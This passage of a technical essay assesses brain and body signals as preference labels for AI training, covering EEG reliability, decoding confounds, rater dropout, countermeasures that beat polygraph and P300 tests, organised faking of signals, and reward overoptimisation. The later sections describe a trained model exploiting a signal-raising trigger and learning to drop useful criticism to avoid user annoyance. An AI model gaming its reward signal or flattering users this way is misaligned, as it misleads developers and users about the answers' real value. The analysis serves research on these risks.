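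The repeatability of EEG measurements varies widely. In the studies that Lopez and colleagues reviewed, the peaks in adults' responses to events had an average ICC across sessions of 0.65 for height and 0.48 for timing. Within a single session, height was more consistent, at 0.77 on a related scale. Some emotional reactions are very stable. In *Temporal Stability of Neural Markers of Motivated and Voluntary Attention*, an early response to erotic pictures, measured as the difference from the response to neutral ones, had an ICC of 0.91.

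| Measure | ICC | Source |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, average of 90 experiments | 0.40 | Elliott and colleagues |
| fMRI, many-voxel models of pain and emotional images | Above 0.75 | *fMRI can be highly reliable* |
| EEG, response to a win, one week apart | 0.62 | Lopez and colleagues |
| EEG, response to a loss, one week apart | 0.81 | Lopez and colleagues |
| EEG, difference between the two | 0.43 | Lopez and colleagues |
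| EEG, difference between errors and correct responses | 0.15 to 0.87 | Lopez and colleagues |
| EEG, early response to erotic minus neutral pictures | 0.91 | *Temporal Stability* |

The three rows on wins and losses show that brain responses to each outcome are more repeatable than the difference between them, which matters for any comparison. *Examining sources of variability in repeated testing of the reward positivity* (Boere, Hammerstrom and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 26 people who played a gambling game five times in about two hours. The players chose between two squares, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the other 10%. The ICC was 0.92 for responses to wins and for responses to losses, but only 0.52 for the difference between the two, called the reward positivity.

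Subtraction removes whatever the two responses share, including lasting features of the person's head, and keeps the errors of both. If two measures have the same variance and the same reliability $R$, and correlate with each other at $r$, the reliability of their difference is

$$R_{\text{difference}} = \frac{R - r}{1 - r}.$$

With $R = 0.92$, a correlation of 0.83 between the responses to wins and losses would produce 0.52. A low value can also mean that people differ little in how strongly they prefer winning, which would not stop a decoder from detecting wins.

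Boere and colleagues report that the reward positivity varied between people with a standard deviation of 1.27 microvolts. Within one person, it varied from test to test with a standard deviation of 2.68 microvolts, even though each test averaged over 100 rounds. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.52 is for the average of all five tests. For a single test, these standard deviations give an ICC of 1.27² / (1.27² + 2.68²), or 0.18.

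### What averaging can and cannot fix

The standard remedy for noise is to repeat the measurement. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ repetitions, provided their errors are independent:

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}.$$

By the Spearman-Brown formula, a measure with a reliability of 0.4 needs six repetitions to reach 0.8, since (6 × 0.4) / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 0.8. The gambling game, with a single-test reliability of 0.18, would need about 18 sessions.

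A reader's second look at an answer differs from the first, so developers could average over different readers instead of repeated readings by one person, but the result would describe the group and not any one reader. They could also collect one noisy label for each of many pairs of answers and let the reward model learn what the preferred answers have in common. This is the more natural choice, and roughly how many more labels it requires can be estimated with information theory.

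If the two answers in a pair are equally likely to be preferred and a label is right with probability $p$ in either case, the label carries

$$1 - H(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At 90% accuracy that is 0.53 bits. At 67%, a realistic level for the better decoders described so far, it is 0.085 bits. A developer therefore needs about six times as many labels from the decoder to get the same information. Six is a best case, which assumes that the reward model wastes nothing. Getting one particular pair right 90% of the time by majority vote takes 13 independent labels at 67%, because each new label partly repeats what the earlier ones already indicated.

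Averaging repeated recordings reduces random noise but not errors that depend on the stimulus, so it can make a decoder more consistent but wrong more often. Suppose a reader truly prefers the warm answer by 1 unit, but the signal also responds to length, which adds 1.5 units to the brisk answer because it happens to be longer. The average reading is then 0.5 units higher for the brisk answer. If the noise in one recording has a standard deviation of 5, the decoder picks the warm answer 46% of the time, which looks like an ordinary weak signal. Averaging 100 recordings reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, and the decoder picks the warm answer only 16% of the time. With 400 recordings, it does so about 2% of the time.

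A high intraclass correlation (ICC) is not evidence that a signal means what researchers think it means. Skull thickness hardly changes from week to week, so a signal that depends on it will have an excellent ICC.

### An image decoder that read the clock

The best-known systematic error in this field involves a 2017 study by Spampinato and colleagues. Six people looked at 2,000 photographs from 40 categories while wearing EEG caps. A neural network identified the category from half a second of EEG with 82.9% accuracy, against 2.5% for guessing. Earlier studies had distinguished at most 12 categories. The researchers also trained an image classifier to reproduce the codes derived from EEG, and described this as transferring human visual abilities to machines.

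The participants had seen all 50 photographs of a category in a row over 25 seconds, followed by a blank screen and the next category. Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, argued that this block design produced the result. EEG drifts slowly for reasons unrelated to the pictures, such as changes in the skin under the electrodes, so recordings made close together resemble each other. The training set contained 80% of the photographs and the test set 10%. A typical test recording therefore came from the same 25 seconds as about 40 training recordings, and the network could identify the category from the drift they shared.

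Li and colleagues found that, on the original data, a network given a single millisecond of EEG from a random moment while the picture was on the screen was still right 93% of the time. The brain can't process a photograph in a millisecond, so the network must have used a signal that persisted. When they filtered out the slow components of the EEG, accuracy fell from about 93% to about 30%.

They then recorded one new person twice. When the photographs were shown in blocks by category, some classifiers were almost perfect without the filter. When the same photographs were shown in random order, every classifier was at chance. They then gave each block of the random-order recording its own arbitrary label, although each block contained pictures from many categories. Accuracy without the filter rose to nearly 100%, which shows that the classifiers were detecting when a signal was recorded rather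 than what was on the screen.

In one study, researchers replaced the EEG-derived codes used to train an image classifier with random numbers, using one random code for each category and adding noise for each picture. The classifier learned to reproduce these at least as accurately as the EEG-derived codes. The training needed only the category labels, so the brain data contributed nothing to it. Anyone who tunes a model on brain recordings can run the same control.

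The original researchers defended part of their result in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They accept that slow activity inflated the 83% accuracy, but after filtering they still reached about 50% on the same data, far above chance. They argue that if drift explained this, a classifier should also be able to identify the neighbouring category from the EEG recorded during the blank screens, and it did so only slightly better than chance. They blame the results of Li and colleagues on fatigue, because that recording lasted over 23 minutes without a break, compared with sessions of about 4 minutes in their own experiment. They argue that tired participants' EEG would contain little except drift.

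The reply by Palazzo and colleagues weakens the claim that drift explains everything. But when they showed the photographs in random order, in a session of about 11.5 minutes, their decoders were also at chance, which they attribute to the weaker signal that random orders produce. The remaining 50% could be real information about the pictures that only appears when they are shown in blocks, or drift that the filter didn't remove. The design can't separate these explanations because each person saw each category in a single stretch of time. Showing every category in several blocks spread over the session, and testing the decoder only on blocks that weren't used to train it, would separate them.

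Experiments on preference can easily repeat the mistake. If raters read ten answers from the better chatbot before a break and ten from the worse one after it, a decoder can learn to detect when an answer was read rather than which answer the rater preferred. In the Tufts recordings, the bad stretch of an episode always came after the good one, so any drift within the episode would have helped the decoder. Researchers can reduce this risk with no extra effort by randomising the order of answers for each rater. They can also check for drift by training a decoder on arbitrary time labels, as Li and colleagues did, and testing whether it succeeds.

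### Why a decoder fails on someone new

When Li and colleagues trained on five of the original participants and tested on the sixth, accuracy fell to between 2% and 4%. This result mixes two problems, because the sixth participant's recordings share no blocks with the training data and come from a different brain.

EEG signals differ between people partly because their anatomy differs. Everyone's cortex folds differently, so a patch of tissue that faces the skull in one person may lie on the side of a fold in another. The same activity can then produce a peak under a different electrode, or a dip instead of a peak. Skull thickness also changes the size of the voltage, and placing the cap a centimetre further back shifts the whole pattern.

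Brain signals also change within a session as a person's state changes. Between the first and last of five tests by Boere and colleagues, the reward positivity shrank by 1.67 microvolts on average, and the P300, the response to target items used in many search experiments, grew by 1.97. A decoder calibrated at the start of a two-hour session would therefore be out of date by the end. Lopez and colleagues point out that players in a decision game may also change strategy from one session to the next, and the related EEG may change with it. Two people reading a chatbot's answer may reach the same verdict through quite different brain activity, for example if one checks each claim and the other judges the tone.

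The most stable information in an EEG recording is often the identity of the person it came from. Lopez and colleagues describe a study that could identify people from their EEG more than a year later. A decoder can use this as another shortcut. If Ana rates nearly everything highly and Ben rates nearly everything poorly, the decoder can predict most of their ratings by recognising which of them is wearing the cap. It would do well on new answers read by Ana and Ben, but fail on answers read by someone new.

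Models can identify some brain states in people they weren't trained on. In *Aligning Shared and Routed Experts for Cross-Subject EEG Generalization* (2026), two baseline models identified sleep stages in such people with a balanced accuracy of 73% to 78%. When detecting which voice a person was attending to, they reached about 73% on one dataset but only 51% to 52% on two others, which is close to guessing if there were two voices. Sleep changes activity across the whole brain, while attention to one voice is a subtler difference that depends heavily on how each dataset was recorded. A mild preference between two good answers is probably more like attention to one voice.

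### Calibration, alignment and pretrained models

Calibration deals with most of these differences at once, but it raised the Tufts decoders only from chance to slightly above chance. It also takes time that the person could spend giving explicit feedback. Iturrate and colleagues needed about 25 minutes for each participant. In that time, a rater who makes one choice a minute with 90% accuracy supplies about 13 bits of information. A decoder that is right 67% of the time would have to label about 156 pairs to supply as much. Some of the calibration time is still useful, because the answers rated to calibrate a preference decoder can also train the reward model. But if the signal drifts over two hours, the rater may have to calibrate again.

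Another approach translates each person's recordings into a shared space. Two people watch the same film or read the same text, which gives two tables of readings, $X_A$ and $X_B$, with a row for each moment and a column for each sensor or voxel. A computer then finds the rotation $Q$ that makes the tables as similar as possible:

$$\min_{Q}\; \lVert X_A - X_B\,Q \rVert^2, \qquad Q^\top Q = I.$$

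A decoder trained on person A can then run on $X_B Q$. If activity that appears in A's first voxel appears in B's third, the rotation $Q$ moves it to the first. B has to sit through the shared material but doesn't have to rate anything, so this can take less effort than calibration.

The method treats every difference between the two tables as a difference in anatomy. This is reasonable for the sound of a voice but not for opinions. Suppose A enjoys the jokes in the film and B finds them offensive. A flexible enough rotation could map B's response onto A's, and the decoder would classify B as enjoying the jokes. Researchers who want to decode preferences should therefore align people's data using neutral material, and check the result on topics where those people are known to disagree.

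The newest remedy is the EEG foundation model, a large model pretrained on EEG from many people, often by filling in hidden stretches of unlabelled recordings, and then adapted to a task with a few labels. *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026) compared these models on a range of tasks, mostly with people whose data the adapted models had not seen. Most of the models beat guessing on most tasks. When the researchers adjusted all of a model's parameters for each task, seven foundation models had a better average rank than EEGConformer, a conventional network designed for EEG. When they kept each model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top, five did, and the leading model changed from CBraMod to BrainOmni.

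These gains appear modest, though ranks give only the order of the models, not the distance between them. Pretraining does not yet produce a decoder that works on anyone without further training. Responses to naturalistic stimuli, which are closer to everyday experience than isolated flashes or tones, were among the hardest to decode, and a chatbot's answer is a stimulus of this kind.

More data may help with noisy recordings. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) reports on models trained on EEG and MEG from 723 people who read or heard five million words in total. Performance kept rising with the amount of data, and the models could recognise words that had not occurred in training. MEG was easier to decode than EEG, but EEG is the one developers could plausibly record from large numbers of raters. Words are also easier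 to label than preferences, because the experimenter knows exactly which word the person saw or heard.

*Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) reports that progress is hard to judge because many datasets are small and noisy, and research groups process and divide them differently, so their scores are not comparable. The review also criticises the common practice of pooling training participants as one population and then adjusting for the new person, since the training participants also differ from each other. It points to the 2025 EEG Foundation Challenge, with recordings from over 3,000 people on six cognitive tasks, as a useful step towards common tests.

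### Who is left after the noisy recordings go

A simpler way to raise accuracy is to drop people with poor signals. Boere and colleagues recruited 34 people and kept the 26 who had clean data in all five tests, which is normal practice in a study of how the brain works. Other studies drop people because the decoder failed on them. For example, the gain of up to 17% in the 2014 study on decoding the relevance of terms came from the 25 participants on whom the decoder had beaten chance.

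Removing a person from a system that collects preferences also removes their vote, and the people removed are unlikely to be a random sample. Skin colour and hair affect the accuracy of fNIRS, EEG electrodes need contact with the scalp, and people with a tremor can't keep still. Illness and injury can also make responses less repeatable. In one study that Lopez and colleagues include, the P300 had an ICC of 0.84 in healthy adults and about zero in people with a brain injury, although there were only seven of them. In another, responses to errors were less consistent in people with psychotic illness than in healthy adults. But one large study found that EEG power was more repeatable in autistic children (0.68) than in other children (0.54).

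Losing more people from one group than another could reverse the majority preference, as an example with invented preferences shows. Suppose 100 people volunteer to choose between a brisk answer and a warm one, and 23 drop out because of poor signals, about the share that Boere and colleagues lost. A group of 20 with thick, tightly curled hair loses 10 members, and the other 80 lose 13. In the first group, 90% prefer the brisk answer, compared with 42.5% in the second. Overall, 52% of the volunteers prefer the brisk answer but only 49% of those who remain do, so the training data will favour the warm one.

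Developers could count each remaining member of the smaller group twice. That works if those who dropped out had the same preferences as those who stayed, which nobody can check without asking the dropouts.

Keeping everyone still leaves their influence unequal. If a correct label counts as +1 and an incorrect one as −1, a person whose decoder is right with probability $p$ pushes the reward model toward their real preference by an average of $2p - 1$ per label. This is 0.6 at 80% accuracy and 0.2 at 60%, so the person with the cleaner signal has three times as much influence after reading the same number of answers. Weighting labels by the decoder's confidence, which many engineers would do to reduce noise, widens the gap. Dividing each person's labels by $2p - 1$ would restore the balance, but it requires a good estimate of $p$ for each person, and at 60% accuracy it multiplies the noise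 by five. If a person's decoder does no better than guessing, $2p - 1$ is zero and this correction is impossible, so the only way to include them is to ask for their preferences directly.

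## Whether people can control or fake the signals

Some supporters of brain and body signals argue that they are harder to fake than ratings because they are involuntary. A rater can choose an answer they dislike, but may be unable to produce a false brain response to it. The Center for Inquiry (2005), a US nonprofit that promotes scientific scepticism, described some measures of brain activity as promising for lie detection because they are so fast and automatic that they should be harder to manipulate. Most of the evidence on whether these signals are harder to fake comes from lie detection, where people have an obvious reason to hide their reactions.

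### How much control people have over each signal

People have the most control over their eyes and faces. They can smile at a dull joke almost as easily as they can rate it highly. But their control is incomplete. In *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with famous faces to countermeasures*, people tried to hide from an eye tracker that they recognised certain faces. Training them with individual feedback was effective, but classifiers could still detect familiarity in the group with the strictest training.

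Breathing is usually automatic, but people can deliberately slow it. Heart rate and sweating are harder to change directly, although movement, breathing and mental images affect them. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a US scientific advisory body, concludes that people can consciously alter every signal a polygraph measures.

The blood-oxygen signals measured by fMRI and fNIRS are slow enough that a person has time to think about something else. People have little time to stop an error-related potential or a P300 in the EEG, but they can decide in advance what to pay attention to, and they can also react to something else.

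People control their breathing far more easily than their skin responses, but a signal that is easy to control isn't always easy to fake in a test. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* describes an experiment in which people manipulated their reactions to two neutral items. This made their hidden knowledge harder to detect from skin responses but not from breathing.

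### Beating lie detectors

A polygraph examiner compares a person's reactions to questions about a crime with their reactions to other questions. Across 52 laboratory datasets with 3,099 examinations, the National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86. This index means the same thing as a decoder's AUC. None of the people tested had been trained in countermeasures, which are deliberate attempts to distort the result. In a series of studies by Honts and colleagues, very brief training made deceptive people substantially less likely to be caught, and examiners were poor at noticing the countermeasures. Most of this evidence came from one research group, and all of the studies used mock crimes with low stakes, so the effect could be larger or smaller in real investigations.

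People can beat a polygraph without suppressing their reaction to the crime question, by producing a stronger reaction to the other questions so that the difference disappears. Preference labels decoded from brain or body signals have the same weakness because they also depend on a comparison. If a decoder marks answer A as preferred whenever its signal is stronger than B's, a rater can reverse the label by reacting more strongly to B.

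*Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information* (Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues, 2004) showed that this also works with EEG. Participants committed a mock crime and then saw a series of words. A sixth of the words were details of the crime, a sixth were targets that required a "yes" response, and the rest were irrelevant. A guilty person should recognise the crime details as rare and meaningful, and produce a larger P300 to them than to the irrelevant words. Some participants learned to give the irrelevant words a private meaning. The table shows how many people each of three methods flagged as guilty.

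| Group | Larger P300 to crime details than to irrelevant words | Response to crime details resembles response to targets | Slower button presses for crime details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, guilty | 9 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Experiment 1, guilty with countermeasure | 2 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Experiment 1, innocent | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Experiment 2, week 1, guilty | 12 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
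| Experiment 2, week 2, with countermeasure | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Experiment 2, week 3, no instruction to use it | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The paper gives a p-value of 0.08 for the fall from 9 to 2 in the first experiment, but the counts imply about 0.009, which is strong evidence for such a small study. In the second experiment, the same people came back each week, and their results had not recovered by the third week, perhaps because some still used the countermeasure or because the irrelevant words still had meaning for them.

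Researchers have since developed more resistant tests. *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information test* describes one that separates recognising a word from deciding whether it is a target. This separation produces a larger P300 to crime details, and the test has resisted several countermeasures. *Countering Countermeasures* (Bowman, Filetti and colleagues, 2014) suggests showing items so quickly that people are barely aware of the ones they don't already recognise, which leaves little time to react strategically. Neither design would suit chatbot answers, because both rely on short items that the experimenter has sorted in advance, while someone reading a 100-word answer has about 25 seconds to decide how to react.

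Mental countermeasures can make fMRI lie detection less accurate, despite the extra detail fMRI provides. Inverse's *2 Simple Mental Tricks Helped Liars Beat a Brain-Scanning Lie Detector Test*, a news report on an experiment by Giorgio Ganis and others, states that accuracy fell by 20 percent when liars used them. Ganis put the laboratory accuracy of such tests in the high 80s and said that fMRI was not reliably better than measures such as skin conductance.

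People who know a device is recording them don't always become harder to read. *Deception research today* describes an fMRI study in which brain activity differed more between lies and true answers when participants believed a lie detector was on.

### Learning from a system's response

In neurofeedback, a computer measures a person's brain activity and displays it in a simple form, such as a bar that rises and falls. The person tries to raise the bar, and many people improve with practice. They don't need to know what the bar measures, because they can try different mental states and keep whatever works, much as a reinforcement learning agent learns from its reward. Biofeedback does the same with signals such as heart rate. The National Research Council lists biofeedback as a possible way to beat a polygraph, but one that researchers had not yet tested.

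People who see an AI system adapt to their brain signals are in a similar loop, with the system's behaviour in place of the bar. Suppose an assistant gives a friendlier answer whenever its decoder detects disapproval. A user who enjoys friendly answers could gradually learn to produce that brain activity more often, without intending to or knowing what the decoder detects. The decoder would still classify this activity as disapproval, even though the activity would no longer show that the user disapproves.

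How well people learn to control their signals should depend on how quickly and clearly the system responds to them individually. Someone who reads 20 answers a day from an assistant that adapts after each one gets feedback 600 times in a month. A rater whose labels are pooled with those of 999 others to train a model released months later has almost no chance to learn from the result. Developers could make this learning harder by updating a system rarely and on data from many people, but the system would then adapt more slowly to each user. Nobody knows how fast people would learn from a chatbot's answers, which are much less consistent feedback than the moving bar on a neurofeedback display.

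### Who has a reason to fake

Paid raters usually want to finish quickly and have their work accepted. Sensors could help catch raters who rush, since an eye tracker can easily detect someone choosing an answer without reading it. But wanting their work accepted could lead even honest raters to manipulate their signals. In a laboratory study of polygraph tests by Honts and others, cited by Rosenfeld and colleagues, 67.7% of guilty participants and 45.8% of innocent ones reported trying countermeasures. According to the National Research Council, countermeasures can also make innocent people look more deceptive. Raters who worry that their brain activity looks wrong might likewise distort a signal that would have been accurate.

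Groups with a stake in the outcome have a stronger motive to fake the signals, and can train their members to do it. In a Caltech news release, the economist Antonio Rangel imagines scanning a random sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway, instead of holding a vote on funding it. Anyone scanned who wanted the highway would have a reason to appear as enthusiastic as possible. A company or political movement could similarly train its members to fake their reactions to a chatbot's answers about it.

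Faked signals could count for more than real ones, because deliberate brain activity is often easier to decode. Many of the fastest brain-computer interfaces rely on users who are trying to communicate. If a decoder is right about honest raters 70% of the time and reads fakers' chosen answers correctly 95% of the time, the earlier formula $2p - 1$ gives an honest rater an average influence of 0.4 per label and a faker 0.9, or 2.25 times as much.

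Suppose honest raters prefer answer A to answer B by 52% to 48%, and an organised group making up a fraction $s$ of all raters wants B to win. With explicit ratings and no mistakes, the group succeeds once $s$ exceeds $0.04(1-s)$, or about 3.8% of raters. With the decoder, it succeeds once $0.9s > 0.016(1-s)$, or about 1.7%. If fakers were no easier to decode than honest raters, the threshold would be 3.8% again. Brain signals therefore protect against organised groups better than explicit ratings do only if the decoder reads faked signals less reliably than real reactions.

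Users who want a flattering system don't have to fake anything, because their pleasure at being praised is real. Involuntary signals can also work against users who want honest criticism. Such a user can press "thumbs up" on a harsh but useful comment, but may be unable to stop a flash of annoyance. A system trained on the annoyance would learn to stop criticising, even though the user, on reflection, wants the criticism.

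### Payments that make honesty worthwhile

Brain signals could also be used to check what people say. Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, tested this on the free-rider problem in economics. Suppose neighbours want to buy a street lamp, and each household pays according to how much it says the lamp is worth. Every household can save money by understating this value, so the lamp may never be bought. Economists have proved that no rules based only on people's reports can always choose the best outcome for the group while also making honesty each person's best strategy, covering the cost exactly, and leaving nobody worse off on average.

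Krajbich and colleagues added fMRI. Ten people played 50 rounds in groups of 5 to 25. In each round, a screen showed a participant how much an imaginary public good was worth to them, either a low value ($0 to $2) or a high one ($8 to $10). The participant then reported a low or a high value. The group bought the good if the reported values added up to more than its cost of $5 per member. A decoder classified the value as low or high from brain activity recorded while the participant looked at the first screen. Participants paid a higher tax if their report and the decoder disagreed.

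A simplified version shows why a weak decoder can be enough. Let $p$ be the decoder's accuracy, $F$ the penalty for a disagreement, and $T$ the amount a person saves by lying. An honest person pays the penalty with probability $1-p$, and a liar with probability $p$. Honesty is the better choice if

$$(2p - 1)\,F > T.$$

If $p = 0.6$ and the saving is $1, the penalty must be more than $5. Honest people still pay it 40% of the time, at an average cost of over $2, so the rules have to return the money in other ways. Under the actual experiment's rules, honesty was the more profitable choice for everyone once the decoder was more than 55% accurate, and everyone could expect to gain from taking part once it was more than 60% accurate.

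Participants reported high values truthfully 99.5% of the time and misreported low values only 3.5% of the time. The group gained 93% of the maximum possible benefit, compared with 23% under the best rules without brain data. But the decoder was right only 56% of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, so it was not clearly better than guessing. The scheme worked because participants believed the decoder worked. The researchers had told them it was about 60% accurate, based on an earlier test, and at the end participants estimated its accuracy at 64%. Classification took place after the experiment, so nobody could find out during it that the decoder was less accurate than they thought.

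The design also assumes that people can't interfere with the measurement. Krajbich and colleagues note that participants gain from a more accurate decoder and so have a reason to cooperate. In the simplified version, only someone who plans to be honest has that reason. Someone who can make the decoder agree with a lie 60% of the time pays no more in penalties than an honest person, and keeps the dollar. Krajbich and colleagues suggest that pupil dilation or facial muscle activity might work in place of fMRI, since the rules need only an informative signal. But people can control their facial muscles well enough to undermine the scheme.

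Applying the idea to people who rate AI answers would be harder. The experimenters assigned the values, so they had correct answers with which to train the decoder, but nobody can assign someone a true preference between two chatbot answers. The amount also appeared on the screen, so the decoder may have detected the number rather than its value to the person. If a decoder for preferences similarly responded to length, paying raters to agree with it would reward them for marking longer answers as better, and their explicit ratings would then reflect the decoder's mistakes.

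### Combining signals, checking behaviour and asking again

Combining signals should make faking harder, since a person would have to control several at once. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine lie-detection techniques but found no serious research on doing so. But a polygraph records several signals, and countermeasures still worked against it. Disagreement between signals is weak evidence of faking, because two decoders that are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, disagree about an honest person 42% of the time.

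Developers could instead check whether a signal fits the person's behaviour, such as how long they took to answer. In the second week of Rosenfeld and colleagues' second experiment, reaction times to the irrelevant words clearly showed the countermeasure, but by the third week they looked normal again. In another experiment described in *Deception research today*, a short training session made reaction times for lies and true answers indistinguishable.

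Any check for faking will also flag many honest people if fakers are rare. The National Research Council gives the example of a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, used on 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. If the test is sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies, it also flags 1,598 innocent employees. Similarly, developers who discard every mismatch between a brain signal and a stated preference also lose the honest mismatches they collected the signal to find.

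Asking the rater again when the signal and the stated choice disagree avoids this. The National Research Council similarly recommended that agencies treat a positive result in polygraph screening only as a trigger for further investigation. Suppose a rater's stated choice is right 90% of the time and a decoder is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. They disagree on 34% of pairs, including 70% of those the rater got wrong. Asking again about randomly chosen pairs would take about twice as many questions to cover as many mistakes. Faking is also less useful, because a false signal leads only to another question.

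A second question can still push people towards the wrong answer, because a rater who hears that their brain activity contradicts their choice may trust the machine and change a correct choice. Similarly, the National Research Council attributes part of the polygraph's usefulness in obtaining admissions to people's belief that it works. Developers could reduce this pressure by also asking about some randomly chosen pairs, without telling raters which questions the signal prompted.

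## What happens when a system is optimised against a brain signal

Even when every rater reacts honestly, a brain signal can become misleading once developers train an AI system to raise it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. How badly a proxy fails depends on its errors and on how much optimisation developers apply.

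### Picking the best of many answers

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 answers to the same question, and their true value to the reader follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best answer has an average value of about 3.24. A developer who can't see the true values might pick the answer with the strongest brain signal. If the signal has a correlation of 0.6 with true value and its errors are random and follow a bell curve, the chosen answer has an expected value of 0.6 × 3.24, or 1.94.

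A signal this good would identify the better of two random answers about 70% of the time, slightly above the 67% used earlier as a realistic level for good decoders. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, predictions from prefrontal activity were right 56% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19. Picking the best of 1,000 answers with that signal would gain only 0.6 standard deviations, slightly more than a perfect judge would gain by choosing between two answers.

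The chosen answer also looks better than it is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the difference. If the proxy score $\hat{x}$ is the true value $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both average zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.6, the fraction is 0.36. The highest of the 1,000 scores is about 5.4, of which 1.94 is value and the rest is luck. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* describes it as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a developer who knows the fraction can discount the score. Searching through more answers also keeps raising the value of the top-scoring one, on average.

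That changes when the errors are sometimes extreme. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are more common than very large true values, the proxy and the goal can become negatively correlated among the options that score highest on the proxy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a theory that does not assume the errors are independent of the goal. Errors in brain signals probably aren't independent of it, since a response to surprise depends on the content of the answer.

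Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trigger, such as a shocking image, that raises the signal by 10 and lowers the answer's true value by 1. The table shows the average true value of the chosen answer.

| Answers to choose from | Chosen by true value | Chosen by signal, random errors only | Chosen by signal, with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.27 |
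| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 | −0.10 |

With 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the trigger, and that answer almost always has the strongest signal. With 10,000, the developer would do better to pick an answer at random. The trigger would hardly show up in an ordinary test of the signal, because it affects only one answer in a thousand.

Training a model on the signal makes this problem worse than using the signal to pick from finished answers, which contain the trigger only by chance. In reinforcement learning, one answer that happens to contain the trigger leads the model to include it slightly more often, which earns more reward, and the model may end up including it every time. *Embedded Agency* describes a related failure called extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves a system outside the range where the proxy and the goal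 were correlated.

### How the true score rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained other reward models, mostly much smaller, on these labels and optimised a language model's answers against them. They then scored the results with the original reward model and called its score the gold reward.

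They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one. When they picked the best of $n$ answers, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers. At $d = 4$, or about 24 million answers, it falls to 0.8. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ in place of $d$ inside the brackets. If the reward models had made only the random errors in the earlier formula, the gold reward would always have risen with the proxy score. Because it eventually fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that the noise must have had a different distribution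 or that there were other kinds of error.

Their labels were also much cleaner than brain data, because the gold model always marked the answer it scored higher. Even with these labels, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Labels that are right 67% of the time carry about a twelfth as much information, so a brain decoder might need to supply about 24,000 to reach that threshold, which would take 400 hours of reading at one pair a minute.

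Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the amount of feedback limits useful optimisation. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, they found that the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

Once $K$ is well above $\log M$, further optimisation cannot improve the result much and may make it worse. More data helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the experiments, raises the formula's value by about 40%.

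Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noise-free ones. That is about the error rate of a good brain decoder, and the formula still fitted well. However, they generated these errors with the Bradley-Terry formula, so the errors fell at random and mostly on pairs of similar quality. The test doesn't show what happens with a decoder that always errs towards surprising answers. They also used a reward model in place of people and left a test with human preferences to future work.

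Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but it doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. This concerns small research groups that label pairs with brain decoders, because a decoder may also favour longer answers.

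### Images and sentences that drive the brain

Experiments on vision and language suggest that many stimuli can move a brain signal far from its usual level, which would make the signal easier to exploit. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review, describes the usual procedure in vision experiments. Researchers show an animal natural images and train a neural network to predict the recorded activity. They use the network to create images that should excite the neurons most, then show these to the animal and compare the responses with the predictions.

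In 2019, Bashivan and colleagues applied this idea to V4, a visual area in macaque monkeys. According to *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, they could control the firing of many V4 sites together and, to some extent, independently. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* uses V4 recordings from three monkeys that had seen natural images and synthetic ones made in this way. The natural images showed objects such as boats, chairs and faces against photographic backgrounds, and the synthetic images were patterns of pixels.

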